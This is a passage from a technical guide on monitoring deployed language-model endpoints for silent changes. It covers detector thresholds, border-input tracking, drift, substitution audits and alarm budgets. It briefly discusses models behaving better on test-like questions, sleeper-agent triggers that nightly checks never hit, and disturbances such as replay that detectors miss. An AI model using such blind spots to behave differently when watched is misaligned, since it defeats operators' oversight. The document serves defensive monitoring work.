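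An AUC doesn't measure how a detector performs at the threshold its operators chose, because it averages over all thresholds, including those at which the alarm would sound every other night. A 5-point rise in the nightly example has an AUC of 0.92, slightly better than the overall result for log probabilities. But with the threshold at 17.5%, the alarm catches that rise on only 16% of nights. A second detector that perfectly separates 84% of changes from noise but can't distinguish the other 16% from noise would also have an AUC of 0.92 (0.84 × 1 + 0.16 × 0.5). It would catch 84% of changes at the same false-alarm rate.

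TinyChange results are probably closer to the second case, since the benchmark mixes obvious changes with tiny ones. The overall AUC also depends on that mix. Adding more one-step variants would lower every detector's overall AUC, even though the detectors themselves would be unchanged.

Operators using a published benchmark should therefore look for the detection rate at a false-alarm rate they can accept, or run the variants through their own frozen detector. The AUC of 0.915 doesn't describe the hourly monitor that Chauvin and colleagues ran on live endpoints. That monitor compared two sets of 24 samples instead of two sets of 10, and its limit of 12 standard deviations was far stricter than most of the thresholds on the ROC curve.

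### Border inputs

Most endpoints don't return log probabilities. In 2026, Chauvin and colleagues tested a detector called B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking) that needs only the first token of each reply. It uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens tie, or nearly tie, as the most likely first token.

At temperature 0, a slight change to the weights doesn't affect the reply if one token is clearly in the lead. If two tokens tie, rounding differences on the server decide between them, so the reply varies from one run to the next. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, and the model then gives the same reply every time. The researchers prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio for a small change goes to zero for ordinary prompts, but goes to infinity for prompts with such ties, called border inputs, for almost every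 direction of change.

Finding border inputs can take many prompts, but it doesn't require access to the model's internals. The tester sends very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce more than one distinct reply. The researchers tried up to 2,000 prompts on each of 131 live endpoints and found at least one border input on 78% of them. Once the tester has five border inputs, they record reference replies to each and collect three new replies to each at every check.

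The test needs several border inputs because an unchanged model often gives three identical replies to a single one by chance. If each input has two equally likely tokens, an unchanged model gives three identical replies to every one of five inputs in only about 1 in 1,000 checks.

On an enlarged TinyChange with nine models and even weaker changes, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9, and 0.87 for a single step of fine-tuning. Running it hourly for a year would cost $2.20 at GPT-4.1 prices. At that cost, the best competing method that uses only replies, a version of model equality testing at temperature 0, reached an AUC of 0.61. Reaching 0.88 with that method would cost $67 a year.

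The live results are harder to interpret. Besides Together AI's redirect, two of the 8 lasting changes may relate to another entry in that company's changelog. Nobody knows how many changes took place on the 45 endpoints where B3IT found none, so only the injected changes can give a detection rate.

A detector this sensitive may also need a new search for border inputs after each alarm because, as Leshin and colleagues point out, a change to the model can remove the ties. Their own fixed set of prompts carries over from one version to the next. The ties are specific to a model. A border input on one endpoint had 2.4 times the odds of another prompt of being one on a second endpoint serving the same model, but only 1.07 times the odds on an endpoint serving a different model.

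### Whether injected changes resemble real ones

Every change in TinyChange alters the weights and affects every request. Many real faults are different, such as an edited system prompt or Anthropic's routing error, which at first affected only 0.8% of requests. B3IT collects 15 replies per check, so if 0.8% of requests are misrouted, a check has only an 11% chance of including even one reply from a wrong server. One odd reply would seldom raise the average enough to trigger the alarm. An AUC of 0.9 on altered weights does not measure how well a detector would catch such a fault.

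Where a record of real faults exists, replaying them is the best check on a test that uses planted ones. *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs* used both kinds, and its checker caught 74.9% of 2,129 planted faults and 9 of 12 real historical bugs (75%). The agreement is encouraging but partly luck, since 9 of 12 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 47 to 91%. The 12 bugs also came from a sample of 29 reported issues, and those that testers manage to replay may be easier to catch than the rest. The paper also reports how often the rule meant to catch each planted fault was the one that did, a practice that is worth copying. This happened in only 65.0% of cases, so roughly one fault in ten set off the alarm for some other reason. An alarm set off by accident in the test may miss a real fault that takes a slightly different form.

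The operators in the nightly example have no such archive, but they can imitate published incidents. They can reproduce Together AI's redirect by pointing the check at a different model for a night. They can also quickly write an instruction like the one Anthropic added to make its coding tool's answers shorter. If that instruction raises the nightly score by 3 points, the alarm will catch it on about 3.6% of nights, and it is better to learn that from a test than from users. For a dated model, the provider may still offer the previous version, so the operators can switch between the two versions to test the alarm on a real update with a known date.

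No collection of injected changes covers everything, so a measured detection rate applies only to the kind of change tested. Operators can defend the claim that a detector "detects 80% of routing faults that affect a quarter of requests", but not the broader claim that it "detects 80% of changes". Changes designed to evade the detector need separate tests.

### Keeping the final test separate

Operators should set the threshold from the baseline and use the injected changes only to measure how often the alarm detects them. If they adjust the threshold until the alarm catches the injected changes, the detection rate they measure will be too high, because they have fitted the threshold to random variation on those particular nights.

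Suppose the operators inject a change that raises the mean to 20%, run it for ten nights, and lower the threshold until all ten scores exceed it. They would report a detection rate of 100%, but a new night with the same change has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring lower than all ten, so the true rate is about 91%. The new threshold would typically be near 16.2%, which would increase false alarms from once in 741 nights to about once in 150. The results from the ten nights would not reveal the lower detection rate or the extra false alarms.

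The choice of what to measure can likewise make a detector look better than it is. Kaplan chose self-interest because it had dropped by about 18 points in his preliminary run. He knew that when a measure is chosen for its large effect, the effect is often partly due to chance, so he wrote new questions before the main experiment. The drop on those questions was 12 points. The preliminary estimate was too imprecise to conflict with this result, but the 12-point figure is more reliable.

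Operators who want to use injected changes for development, for instance to choose between two scores or to set the allowance in a CUSUM, can first divide them into a development group and a test group, preferably by kind of change rather than by night. Testing a detector on the same system prompt edits used to develop it, even on other nights, shows only that it detects those edits. Testing it on a change of model or a routing fault gives better evidence of how it will handle unfamiliar changes. In *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs*, independent designers made the changes for some of the test sets. The paper's checker caught 72.7% of 220 faults in a held-out collection, close to the 74.9% it caught in the main set. False alarms rose from none on 335 harmless changes in the main set to 5 on 170 (2.9%) in the held-out collection.

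If the frozen detector fails the final test and the operators fix it, the injected changes in that test become part of the development data, and the operators will need new ones for the next test.

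## Testing the alarm against changes that are hard to see

Most of the injected changes described so far happen overnight and affect every question on the list. Real changes can also build up over weeks, reach only some users, or appear only in a setting that the check never uses. An adversarial sensitivity test looks for gaps like these in the detector's coverage. The tester uses knowledge of the detector to pick the changes the detector is most likely to miss, and reports the worst detection rate as well as the average. The tester keeps the threshold and the alarm budget fixed, where the alarm budget is the number of false alarms the operators accept in a given period. The tester works for the operators, who can then close any gaps or at least document them.

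A detection rate means little unless the false alarm rate is fixed. In one of Şenol's tests on Llama 3 70B, a score computed without known correct answers flagged 11 of 18 conversations with a scheduled drift, but also 6 of 12 without one. Epidemiologists avoid this problem by comparing outbreak detectors at the same alert rate. *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance* (Jackson, Baer and colleagues, 2007) added 310 simulated outbreaks to real daily counts and compared six detectors, each set to an alert rate of 1%.

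When a tester tries many changes, the worst result is partly due to chance. If the alarm truly catches each of ten changes on 80% of nights, and the tester tries each change for 20 nights, the lowest of the ten measured rates will typically be about 65%. The tester should repeat the worst case on new nights before reporting it.

### Slow drift and rolling baselines

Suppose the share of unacceptable answers in the nightly example rises by 0.5 percentage points a night. With a fixed baseline of 10%, the mean score reaches the 17.5% threshold after 15 nights. Because scores vary by chance, one usually crosses the threshold sooner, on about the 11th night on average.

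CUSUM's advantage over the single-night threshold grows as the drift gets slower. Ignoring chance, a CUSUM with h = 6 reaches its limit on night 10 of this drift. At 0.1 points a night, it takes 30 nights, while the mean score takes 75 to reach the single-night threshold. Statisticians have long treated steady trends separately from sudden jumps. *Evaluation of control charts under linear trend* (1991) compared Shewhart, CUSUM and EWMA charts on steady trends.

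A rolling baseline changes the picture. If the baseline is the average of the previous w nights and the score rises by r points a night, the average lags behind tonight's mean by

r × (w + 1)/2

If the mean score rises by 0.5 points a night, it is at most 5.25 points above its average over the previous 20 nights. The threshold is 7.5 points above that average, so the mean score never reaches it, however bad the model becomes.

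Random variation would still set off the alarm on about one night in five if sigma stayed at 2.5 points. But a monitor that recalculates the mean often recalculates sigma from the same nights, and the drift raises sigma to about 3.9 points. The threshold then moves to nearly 12 points above the mean, and the alarm sounds on only about 2% of nights. Fifty nights of this drift add 25 points to the failure rate.

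Public health agencies also face this problem because they often work with short, recent baselines. One rule in the Early Aberration Reporting System, a widely used set of outbreak detectors, raises an alarm when today's count exceeds the mean of the previous seven days by three standard deviations. A second version leaves a two-day gap between the baseline and today. Watkins, Eagleson and colleagues (2008), in *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus*, explain that the gap keeps the early days of a slowly growing outbreak out of the baseline. *Syndromic Surveillance Using Veterinary Laboratory Data* describes a version with a 50-day baseline and a 10-day gap.

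A gap of g nights adds r × g to the lag. In the nightly example, a 10-night gap raises the lag to 10.25 points, enough to cross the 7.5-point line but not the 12-point line from a recalculated sigma. With any rolling baseline, the mean score never crosses the line if the drift is slow enough. With sigma held at 2.5 points, that limit is about 0.7 points a night for the 20-night baseline without a gap and 0.4 with the 10-night gap.

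*Modeling emergency department visit patterns for infectious disease complaints* describes a test in which researchers added simulated outbreaks to counts of emergency department visits, then compared the counts with a forecast. Correcting the forecast with recent errors did not improve detection, because the corrected forecast absorbed part of any outbreak that lasted several days. Page's cumulative test did better than testing each day separately.

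Watkins and colleagues compared detectors on 15 outbreaks that two epidemiologists had identified in records from Western Australia. At about one false alarm every 200 days, a CUSUM with a 28-day baseline caught 9 of the outbreaks (60%) within a week, while a CUSUM with a 7-day baseline caught 6 (40%). A difference of three outbreaks is only weak evidence for longer baselines.

A rolling baseline makes sense for disease counts because they vary by season. The operators in the nightly example should keep a fixed baseline, since scores on a fixed list of questions have no seasonal pattern. If they want a rolling baseline for scores on live traffic, they can run it alongside a fixed one and compare the two means every month.

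### The Boiling Frog study

*The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) studied gradual drift in four simulated robots, not language models. Each robot had a world model, a neural network trained to predict the robot's next sensor readings from its current readings and its action. The drift score was the squared error of this prediction.

After 300 normal steps, Hong added an error to the velocity readings that grew by a fixed amount at every step, for up to 700 steps. Hong tried 16 rates of growth, with 80 runs for each combination of conditions, and three kinds of detector:

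- a detector that smoothed the prediction error and counted how many standard deviations it lay above the baseline
- a detector that watched the variance of the prediction error
- a detector that compared the prediction error with the 95th or 99th percentile of the baseline

With every detector, the detection rate rose from near zero to near 100% over a narrow range of drift rates. The position of that range depended on the detector's settings and on the robot. For HalfCheetah, a running robot, it lay anywhere from 0.0003 to 0.004 units per step. For three of the four robots taken individually, a simple formula predicted the position well from the detector's settings, but a single formula for all four did poorly. The one-legged Hopper needed the fastest drift before a detector detected it, even though it had the smallest normal prediction error.

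Hopper also fell over before the alarm could sound. At one moderate drift rate, it fell after about 25 steps on average, while the detectors needed about 50 steps of data. Drift was not the only cause, since Hopper also fell in about half of its runs with almost no drift. A nightly check would also be too late to warn anyone about a fault that does its damage in an afternoon.

The detectors were not held to the same false-alarm rate, so they are hard to compare. On the robot Walker2d, they gave false alarms in 12 to 44% of runs with almost no drift. After Hong corrected for this, their detection limits converged on about 0.002 units per step, so most of the apparent difference between them came from their false-alarm rates. CUSUM gave false alarms in more than 95% of runs without drift. Hong attributes this to the prediction error wandering even in normal operation, which violates an assumption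 of CUSUM.

Hong tested an error that rose and fell in regular waves, and no detector flagged it at any strength. Hong concludes that monitors of this kind can't detect such drift because the highs and lows cancel. That explanation is doubtful, since squared errors can't cancel and the percentile detector did no smoothing. The strengths of the waves and the steady drifts were also not comparable. A steady drift of strength 0.01 moved the readings by 7 units by the end of a run, while a wave of strength 0.01 never moved them by more than 0.01. Only the strongest waves were as large as the steady drifts that some detectors caught. The detectors may be unable to detect waves even of that size, but most of the waves they missed were much smaller.

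### Changes in part of the traffic

A large change in a small part of the traffic can look like a small change overall. If the failure rate rises by 30 points on 16% of requests, the overall score rises by 4.8 points, which is less than two sigmas. The nightly alarm catches that on about 14% of nights.

Suppose the affected requests are all of one kind, such as legal questions, which make up 32 of the 200 nightly questions. With a normal failure rate of 10%, about 3 of the 32 answers are bad on a typical night, compared with about 13 after the change. The operators could divide the whole list into six groups of about this size and set a limit for each. These limits would need to be harder to trigger than the limit for a single score, to keep the total number of false alarms down. The table assumes that all questions are equally likely to fail and that answers within a group are independent.

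| Scores and limits | False alarms per night | Detection: 30-point rise in one group | Detection: 10-point rise everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score above 17.5% | 0.14% | 14% | 84% |
| Any of six groups with at least 11 bad answers | about 0.15% | 80% | 27% |
| Overall score above 18%, or any group with at least 12 bad answers | about 0.1% | 68% | 79% |

Separate scores alone lose most of the power to detect a general decline. The combination lowers detection of a general change by only 5 points and raises detection of a concentrated one by more than 50, with no more false alarms than before. The operators should set each group's limit from that group's own baseline, since some kinds of question are harder than others.

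Dividing requests into groups helps only if the change affects some groups more than others. Anthropic's 2025 routing error depended on which server received a request, so if requests had been grouped by subject, the bad answers would have been spread over all six groups. For scattered changes like this, looking for individual strange replies can work better than averaging.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, built an audit on this idea. It looks for providers that secretly answer some requests with a cheaper model. The auditor needs the weights of the advertised model, runs a private copy, and calculates how surprising each reply is to that copy:

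z = Σ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σ vₜ)

Here sₜ is minus the log probability of token t, and Hₜ and vₜ are the mean and variance that sₜ would have if the advertised model had written the token. The audit first finds the temperature that brings the sum of the batch's scores closest to zero, which removes most of the effect of harmless differences in settings. It then counts the replies with z above 3.

The researchers set the limit on that count by simulating honest providers with 16 to 19 different configurations, taking the 95th percentile of the count for each, and using the highest of those values. On 26 real endpoints that they classed as honest, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% per audit. That may be fine for an occasional audit, but nightly audits of the worst of those endpoints would raise a false alarm about twice a month.

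The researchers then mixed in replies from other models at a rate of 10% and audited 200 requests at a time. Over 16 combinations of model, substitute and reply length, the median detection rate was 99%, but the average was about 80% and the lowest was zero. The zero came from long replies by the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform. With short replies, the audit caught the same substitute 42% of the time. With long replies, doubling the number of requests did not help, and even at a substitution rate of 25% the detection rate was only 7%.

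Tests that compare whole distributions of text do worse on mixtures. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed replies from a model with replies from a quantized version of the same model. When a fifth of the replies came from the quantized version, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate detected the mixture only about 5% of the time, which is no better than chance.

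A change can also affect only part of the period that the detector examines. In *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026), a monitor for panels of language models compares each member's pattern of right and wrong answers in two periods. When a member had turned bad for a tenth of the second period, the drift score was 0.036, barely above the noise of 0.033. When it had turned bad for a fifth of the period, the score was 0.074. Shorter periods would dilute such a change less, but each would contain fewer answers, so the scores would be noisier.

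### Changes that appear only in some settings

Some changes do not appear at all under the conditions of the check. Kaplan's fine-tuned model, for example, looked almost unchanged with its reasoning on but badly changed with it off. The tester should list the settings in which people use the model, including system prompts, languages, conversation lengths, reasoning modes and busy hours, and run the injected changes in the settings that the nightly check leaves out.

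*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) covers a harder case, models that misbehave only when a particular trigger is present. Its detector turns each reply into a vector, measures the distance from the average of known safe replies, and flags a reply that lies too many standard deviations out. The cut-off is set by how well it separates safe replies from bad ones, so the method requires examples of the bad behaviour. As with the caching bug in Claude Code, no threshold can help if the nightly questions never contain the trigger, so the operators would also have to score a sample of real traffic.

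A dishonest provider might also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the advertised model, as Cai and colleagues point out. A model might itself behave better on questions that look like tests. Kaplan found no sign of this, but he tested only two small models.

The operators can check for both possibilities with a second list. Each night they ask 200 new questions that resemble those of real users, and never reuse them. They then subtract the fixed list's score from the new list's score and set a separate baseline for the difference. Most of what varies from night to night affects both lists alike, so if the lists are equally hard on average, the difference has a sigma of at most about 3 points. If users' failure rate doubles to 20% while the fixed list stays at 10%, the difference crosses a three-sigma threshold on about 63% of nights, and a weekly average would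 almost certainly reveal the change. This requires a steady supply of new questions and twice as much marking.

### Evidence from an industrial plant

Industrial plants have monitored their equipment in this way for decades, and their engineers face the same question about deliberate disturbances. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) tested 11 detectors on records from a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium and from a standard simulation of a chemical plant. He wrote nine disturbances based on an analysis of how the sodium loop's controls could go wrong, and applied them to recorded data. Seven could also run on the simulated plant. Each disturbance had four strengths, and Blakely mainly reports results for the second, which goes well beyond normal operation but stays within each instrument's allowed range, so an ordinary limit alarm would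 not go off.

He fixed the allowed false-alarm rate before seeing any results. The detectors that score every reading make a decision every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day, so a rate of 0.1% means about three false alarms a day. For five of the disturbances, the table shows the share of disturbed readings that the best detector of each type flagged at that rate. The classical detectors use statistical methods such as principal component analysis, and the neural ones learn to reconstruct or predict normal readings.

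| Disturbance | Real plant, classical | Real plant, neural | Simulator, classical | Simulator, neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes that look like an operator's | 100% | 12% | 100% | 1% |
| Sensor drift with dropouts | 100% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Related readings shifted together | 100% | 2% | 100% | 41% |
| Oscillating flow | 6% | 1% | 100% | 34% |
| Replay of earlier readings | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

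The best classical detectors averaged 78% over all nine disturbances on the real plant, but they almost always missed one disturbance and always missed another. The average is also too high as an estimate of performance in practice, because it uses whichever detector did best on each disturbance, and an operator can't know that in advance.

Every type of detector missed the replay, presumably because replayed readings are real readings from normal operation. In the nightly example, the equivalent would be a provider returning stored replies from before a change. The score would look perfect, but exact copies of last month's replies would be suspicious, because long replies almost never repeat word for word at the application's ordinary temperature.

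AUC made the detectors look much better than the fixed budget did. When a disturbance pinned sensors to abnormal values on the real plant, one neural detector had an AUC of 0.965, yet no neural detector flagged more than about 10% of the disturbed readings at the 0.1% budget. AUC was more useful for diagnosing why a detector failed. A detector that responds to sudden changes had an AUC of 1.000 on four disturbances, but 0.500 on one that shifts readings by a constant amount, because a constant shift does not change the differences between successive readings. On the pinned sensors its AUC was about 0.44, worse than chance, because a frozen sensor's readings vary less than a healthy one's. Two detectors that respond to different things can together detect more kinds of disturbance than two of the same kind.

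Detectors that did well on the simulator tended to do well on the real plant, though the correlation was moderate and Blakely does not claim it is statistically significant. The detection rates on the simulator did not match those on the plant, as the oscillating flow shows. For AI monitors, this is a reason to measure detection rates on the model and questions in use, even when the detector was chosen with the help of a published benchmark.

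The low detection rates are less of a problem than they seem, because they count individual readings rather than whole disturbances. An hour of oscillating flow contains 120 readings. At 6%, a detector would flag about seven of them, compared with about one false alarm every eight hours in normal operation, and an engineer might well notice. Other limits of the study could make the detectors look better than they are. Blakely set the thresholds on the detectors' training data, so the reported false-alarm rates may be too low. None of his disturbances changed in response to the detector, so the results don't estimate how well the alarms would work against someone who had studied them.

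### What a passed test shows

For the nightly example, a report on four hard cases might look like this, with the threshold frozen at 17.5% and one false alarm expected in about two years:

| Change | Chance of an alarm within a week |
|---|---|
| 10-point rise on every kind of question | almost 100% |
| 30-point rise on 16% of questions | 65% |
| Rise of 0.5 points a night | 14% |
| Some questions get worse and equally many get better | 1% |

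The average detection rate is 45% and the worst is 1%, the same as the false-alarm rate. The average depends on which changes the tester included, so the operators can't use it to predict how many future changes the alarm will catch. The worst case is more informative because it shows them where to add a check. For the last row, they could compare each question's recent marks with its earlier ones, as they did when they checked the baseline for changes.

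Suppose the operators add that check, a CUSUM, and separate scores for groups, and the alarm then catches all four changes. Like any measured detection rate, that result holds only for the changes tested. The operators can't use statistics to generalize to other changes, as they could from a random sample of nights to other nights, because the tester chose the changes rather than drawing them at random from everything that might happen.

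Further testing narrows this gap but can't close it. Any score reduces thousands of words to a few numbers, and some changes in the words leave those numbers the same. Other changes affect only questions that aren't on the list. When users' complaints reveal a real change that the alarm missed, the operators should add it to the test, because it is more useful there than another imagined change.

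## Choosing between false alarms and missed changes

Shewhart chose three-sigma limits because they seemed economical in factories. Operators can likewise work out an economical threshold for their own monitor if they have measured how often its alarm sounds, both when the model is unchanged and when it has changed by a known amount.

### Putting a price on each error

The expected yearly cost of a threshold is

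cost = F × c<sub>F</sub> + N × D × c<sub>D</sub>

where F is the number of false alarms a year, c<sub>F</sub> the cost of investigating one, N the number of real changes a year, D the average number of days until the alarm catches a change, and c<sub>D</sub> the cost of each of those days. The formula leaves out the investigation that follows a real alarm, because a lasting change leads to one at any threshold.

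Suppose each investigation in the nightly example costs $400. Suppose also that once a year the share of unacceptable answers rises by 5 percentage points and stays there until someone acts, which costs $200 a day. These costs are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Threshold | False alarms a year | Days until the alarm | Cost of false alarms | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
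| 15% (two sigmas) | 8.3 | 2 | $3,320 | $400 | $3,720 |
| 17.5% (three sigmas) | 0.5 | 6.3 | $200 | $1,260 | $1,460 |
| 20% (four sigmas) | 0.01 | 44 | $5 | $8,790 | $8,800 |

Three sigmas is the cheapest of these unless each day the rise goes undetected costs more than about $730, in which case two sigmas is cheaper, or less than about $5, in which case four sigmas is. The cheapest possible threshold is about 2.8 sigmas, or 17%, but it saves only $140 a year compared with three, so rough estimates of the costs are good enough. Switching to a CUSUM detector with h = 5 saves more, because it gives fewer false alarms than the three-sigma rule and catches the rise in about four nights, for a total of about $960.

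By the same arithmetic, an alarm can cost more than having none. If users would report the fault after two weeks anyway, having no alarm costs $2,800 a year, less than the two-sigma alarm.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, found this problem in simulated robot arms. Their monitors stop an attempt that seems to be failing and start it again. Stopping a doomed attempt early saves time, while stopping a good one wastes a reset and a new attempt. The break-even false-alarm rate is

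f* = p/(1 − p) × d × (saving from stopping a failure early) / (extra cost of a needless restart)

where p is the share of attempts that fail and d is the share of failures that the monitor catches. Even an ideal detector that recognised every failure immediately could afford false alarms on only 2.0 to 3.3% of successful attempts. One monitor that the researchers tuned to a nominal 5% cost more than never intervening. Conventional measures of accuracy and timing had favoured the real monitors in 61 of 75 verdicts, but none of them beat never intervening in any of 15 comparisons. Every failure in these simulations ended in a timeout, so an early stop could save only time. A monitor that prevents lasting damage could afford more false alarms.

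In *KAISEN*'s tests on synthetic patients, raising the CUSUM limit from 4 to 8 sigmas cut false alarms across 48 runs from 59 to 11. It also reduced the number of changes detected from 41 to 38 and raised the average delay in detecting them from 1.46 to 2.87 windows of 1,200 patients. If a missed change counts as a delay of 20 windows, the rest of its run, degraded models scored about 131,000 more patients under the stricter limit, or about 2,700 for each false alarm avoided. But each run had only 12 monitored windows before its change. In practice, the time before a change would usually be much longer, so the stricter limit would avoid more false alarms for the same added delay.

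### How likely an alarm is to be real

The base rate is how often changes happen. When changes are rare, even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real ones, because on most nights nothing has changed.

Suppose that a 5-point rise begins on one night in 100. Leaving out the later nights of each rise, 10,000 nights include 100 first nights and 9,900 unchanged nights. A three-sigma threshold catches 16% of the rises on their first night, so it produces 16 real alarms and 13 false ones, and 54% of its alarms are real. A two-sigma threshold catches 50 rises but produces 225 false alarms, so only 18% of its alarms are real. If a rise begins only once a year, the share of alarms that are real drops to 24% at three sigma and 6% at two sigma.

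A lasting change has more chances to set off the alarm on later nights. If a rise begins after 100 quiet nights on average, and each one lasts until an alarm sounds and the operators fix it, then in the long run 88% of alarms are real at three sigmas and 31% at two. The lower figures apply when everything was fine the day before the alarm.

How far the score exceeds the threshold matters too. If the only possibilities are no change and a 5-point rise that began tonight, the odds that the rise is real are

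odds = (1/99) × e^(2(z − 1))

where z is the score in sigmas above the baseline mean. A score of exactly 17.5% gives a probability of 36%, and a score of 20% gives 80%. Operators should therefore record the score itself as well as the fact that the alarm sounded.

These probabilities lead to a simple rule for when to act. If q is the probability that a change is real, a needless response costs (1 − q) × C<sub>FP</sub> on average and ignoring the alarm costs q × C<sub>FN</sub>, where C<sub>FP</sub> is the cost of a false alarm and C<sub>FN</sub> the cost of a miss. Acting is cheaper when

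q > C<sub>FP</sub> / (C<sub>FP</sub> + C<sub>FN</sub>)

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies this rule to computer-security alerts. If missing an attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, analysts should follow up any alert that has more than a 1/11 (9.1%) probability of being a real attack. In the nightly example, the probability of a rise reaches 9.1% at a score of 15.4% if a rise begins on one night in 100, and at a score of 17% if one begins once a year. Using the rule requires a reasonable estimate of the base rate, which few operators have for their own endpoint.

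### Fixed alarm budgets

Many operators can't say how much harm a missed change would do, but they know how many investigations they have time for. They can set an alarm budget and choose the threshold that catches the most changes within it. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), which concerns monitors that read the internal activity of AI agents, describes both this approach and the alternative of weighing stated benefits and costs. It also notes that an overall budget does not limit false alarms within each group of tasks. If several applications share one threshold, one of them could use most of the budget.

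In the nightly example, allowing two false alarms a year means a false alarm rate of 0.55% a night, which puts the threshold at 2.54 sigmas, or 16.4%. If the baseline is short, the 2.54 multiplier needs the usual correction.

In *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors*, Bridges, Jamieson and Reed (2017) use a limit on expected alerts to set the threshold for about 2,500 detectors on a computer network, which together scored more than 1.5 million events in five hours. Each detector has a model of normal traffic and converts each event into a p-value. If the models are right, the expected number of alerts is at most the p-value threshold times the number of events. A limit of 30 alerts for 1.5 million events therefore gives a threshold of 0.00002 for every detector, whatever it measures.

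Exceeding the false-alarm budget suggests that the model of normal behaviour is wrong. With a budget of two false alarms a year, three or more within three months would happen only about 1.4% of the time if results from different nights were independent. Operators who investigate three such alarms and find no change should check their baseline before raising the threshold.

An alarm budget implies a ratio between the cost of undetected change and the cost of an investigation. With one 5-point rise a year, a three-sigma threshold minimizes total cost only if a day of undetected change costs about a sixth as much as an investigation. If the operators think a day of undetected change costs closer to ten times as much as an investigation, their budget is too small.

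### Thresholds with the best F1 score

Researchers with labelled examples often choose the threshold with the highest F1 score. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, recall is the share of real changes that raise an alarm, and F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of real changes caught, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed changes. A false alarm and a missed change lower the score equally, and nights with neither a change nor an alarm don't affect it.

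Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, use F1 to set a drift limit for a model that repeatedly revises its own answers. Their drift score combines changes in meaning, vocabulary, format and the distribution of replies. People labelled which replies had drifted. The researchers describe choosing the best threshold for each type of task, but they report the same value, 0.44, for code, mathematics and truthfulness. They calibrated on 54 observations, three from each of 18 tasks, which leaves 18 observations per type. This is very little data for locating a threshold, especially since observations from the same task are probably alike.

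Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *DART*, look for explanations that became more harmful after fine-tuning. A classifier rates the toxicity of the old and new explanations, and the alarm sounds when the difference exceeds a threshold. The researchers describe their choice as a point on the ROC curve, but they picked the point with the highest F1, so their rule is the same as Sahoo and colleagues'. They measured precision and recall on 400 pairs that people had labelled, and the F1 column follows from those figures:

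| Threshold | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 (chosen) | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| 0.03 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.53 |

For every 100 harmful explanations, the lowest threshold catches 91 and raises about 66 false alarms, while the chosen one catches 81 and raises about 32. The lowest threshold is therefore better if missing one harmful explanation is worse than raising about 3.4 false alarms. In this project, a second AI model reviews each flagged case, which takes few resources, so there is a good argument for the lowest threshold.

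F1 also depends on how common changes are in the labelled data. Suppose the operators in the nightly example label equal numbers of unchanged nights and nights with an injected 5-point rise. F1 is then highest at a threshold of about 12.1%, which an unchanged model exceeds on one night in five. If only 1% of the labelled nights contain a rise, the best threshold is about 16.2%. Injected changes are usually far more common in a test set than real changes are in use, so the threshold with the best F1 in the test can be much too low in use.

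Another common rule sets the threshold at the point on the ROC curve where the detection rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by the most. For the same rise, that threshold is 12.5%, halfway between the two means, and it gives 58 false alarms a year. The table compares the rules for a 5-point rise.

| Rule | Assumption about costs | Assumption about frequency | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost | Stated: $400 per investigation, $200 per day | Stated: one rise a year | 17% |
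| Budget of two false alarms a year | Implied by the budget | None stated | 16.4% |
| Best F1, half the labelled nights changed | Both errors count equally | Same as in the labelled nights | 12.1% |
| Best F1, 1% of the labelled nights changed | Both errors count equally | Same as in the labelled nights | 16.2% |
| Largest gap on the ROC curve | Both errors cost the same | Half of all nights changed | 12.5% |

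Choosing a detector by its F1 score can also lead to the wrong choice. *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* (2026) compares neural networks that detect faults in machines with little data of their own. One network had a lower expected cost than its strongest rival only if a false alarm cost more than about half as much as a missed faulty period. The calculation assigns a cost to each period separately, whereas real maintenance costs depend mostly on when the first alarm comes.

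*costream* (2025) weighted a missed fall ten times as heavily as a false alarm and found that two wearable fall detectors caught nearly the same share of falls (88% and 89%). However, one gave 3.60 false alarms an hour and the other 1.68. Increasing the weight on missed falls further did not always change the threshold, so the choice of detector can matter more than the exact weight.

### Changes too small to matter

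With enough data, a detector can find changes too small to be worth fixing. Suppose a busy application grades 100,000 live answers a day and 10% are unacceptable. Random variation among individual answers gives that daily share a standard deviation of only about 0.1 percentage points. A rise of half a percentage point would therefore be about five standard deviations, but it would add only one unacceptable answer in every 200, which the operators may be willing to tolerate.

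A tolerance margin is the largest change the operators have decided to accept. They should set it before they see an alarm, by asking how large a rise would make them switch models, pay for repairs or warn users. They can't base it on the minimum detectable change, because that depends on the detector's noise and not on the users.

Suppose the operators in the nightly example accept rises of up to 3 points. To measure a suspected change, they compare the next 14 nights with the 28 baseline nights. The difference has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so its 95% interval extends 1.6 points on either side of the estimate.

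| Estimated rise | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | −0.6 to 2.6 | Any rise is within the margin, so no action |
| 2 points | 0.4 to 3.6 | There is a rise, but it may be within the margin, so keep measuring |
| 5 points | 3.4 to 6.6 | The rise is larger than the margin, so act |

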